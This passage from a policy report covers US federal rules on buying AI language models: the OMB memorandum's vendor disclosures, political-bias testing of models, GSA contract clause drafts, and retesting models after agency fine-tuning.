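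Agencies must request from every vendor an acceptable use policy, guidance for users, a way to report outputs that violate the principles, and a document summarizing the model, system or data. They can also choose to request the results of the vendor's bias tests, for which the memorandum gives pairs of prompts on political topics as an example.

| | Paraphrase tests | Results by topic | Retesting after changes |
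|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's evaluation | No | No | Intended as a way to track progress, with no fixed schedule |
| Anthropic's evaluation | No | No | Repeated for new models |
| OMB memorandum | Not required | Not required | Not required; agencies should consider requesting updated disclosures |

Hickok criticises the memorandum for relying on vendors to evaluate themselves, although an earlier OMB memorandum on buying AI calls for independent evaluation. Hickok also objects that agencies have to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", and the government had already signed contracts with most of the large developers.

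The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for many agencies, has turned the principles into a contract clause. Its first draft, from March 2026, required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply. It also let the government assess a system and suspend its use until the contractor had fixed any problems, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's *What GSA’s New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). Another law firm, Baker Botts, objects in *GSA’s New AI Clause* that the draft had no standard for distinguishing ideological content from a legitimate safety measure.

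The June draft was stricter. It dropped the reference to commercial efforts and required contractors to ensure compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. Without an agreed test and tolerance, it is hard to say what compliance would mean. A vendor whose model treats 98.3% of paired requests even-handedly could claim to comply, and an agency could cite the other 1.7% as evidence that it doesn't.

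GSA issued the clause on 1 October 2026, ahead of formal rulemaking (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It took effect on 19 October and includes some changes that industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Contractors should take their testing duties from this final text, since the drafts differed on how strict those duties were. The Pentagon followed with guidance to its own buyers later that month (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements to support Trump’s ‘truth-seeking’*).

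The OMB memorandum applies to every language model an agency buys, even if the agency later modifies it. Fine-tuning by the agency is a particular weak point because the vendor's documents describe the model before those changes. Under the memorandum, an agency that develops its own model should document whether and how it repeats its evaluations. An agency that fine-tunes a purchased model could voluntarily do the same. It could also use the optional part of the memorandum to request the vendor's results for each pair of prompts, then use them as a topic-by-topic baseline for its own retest.
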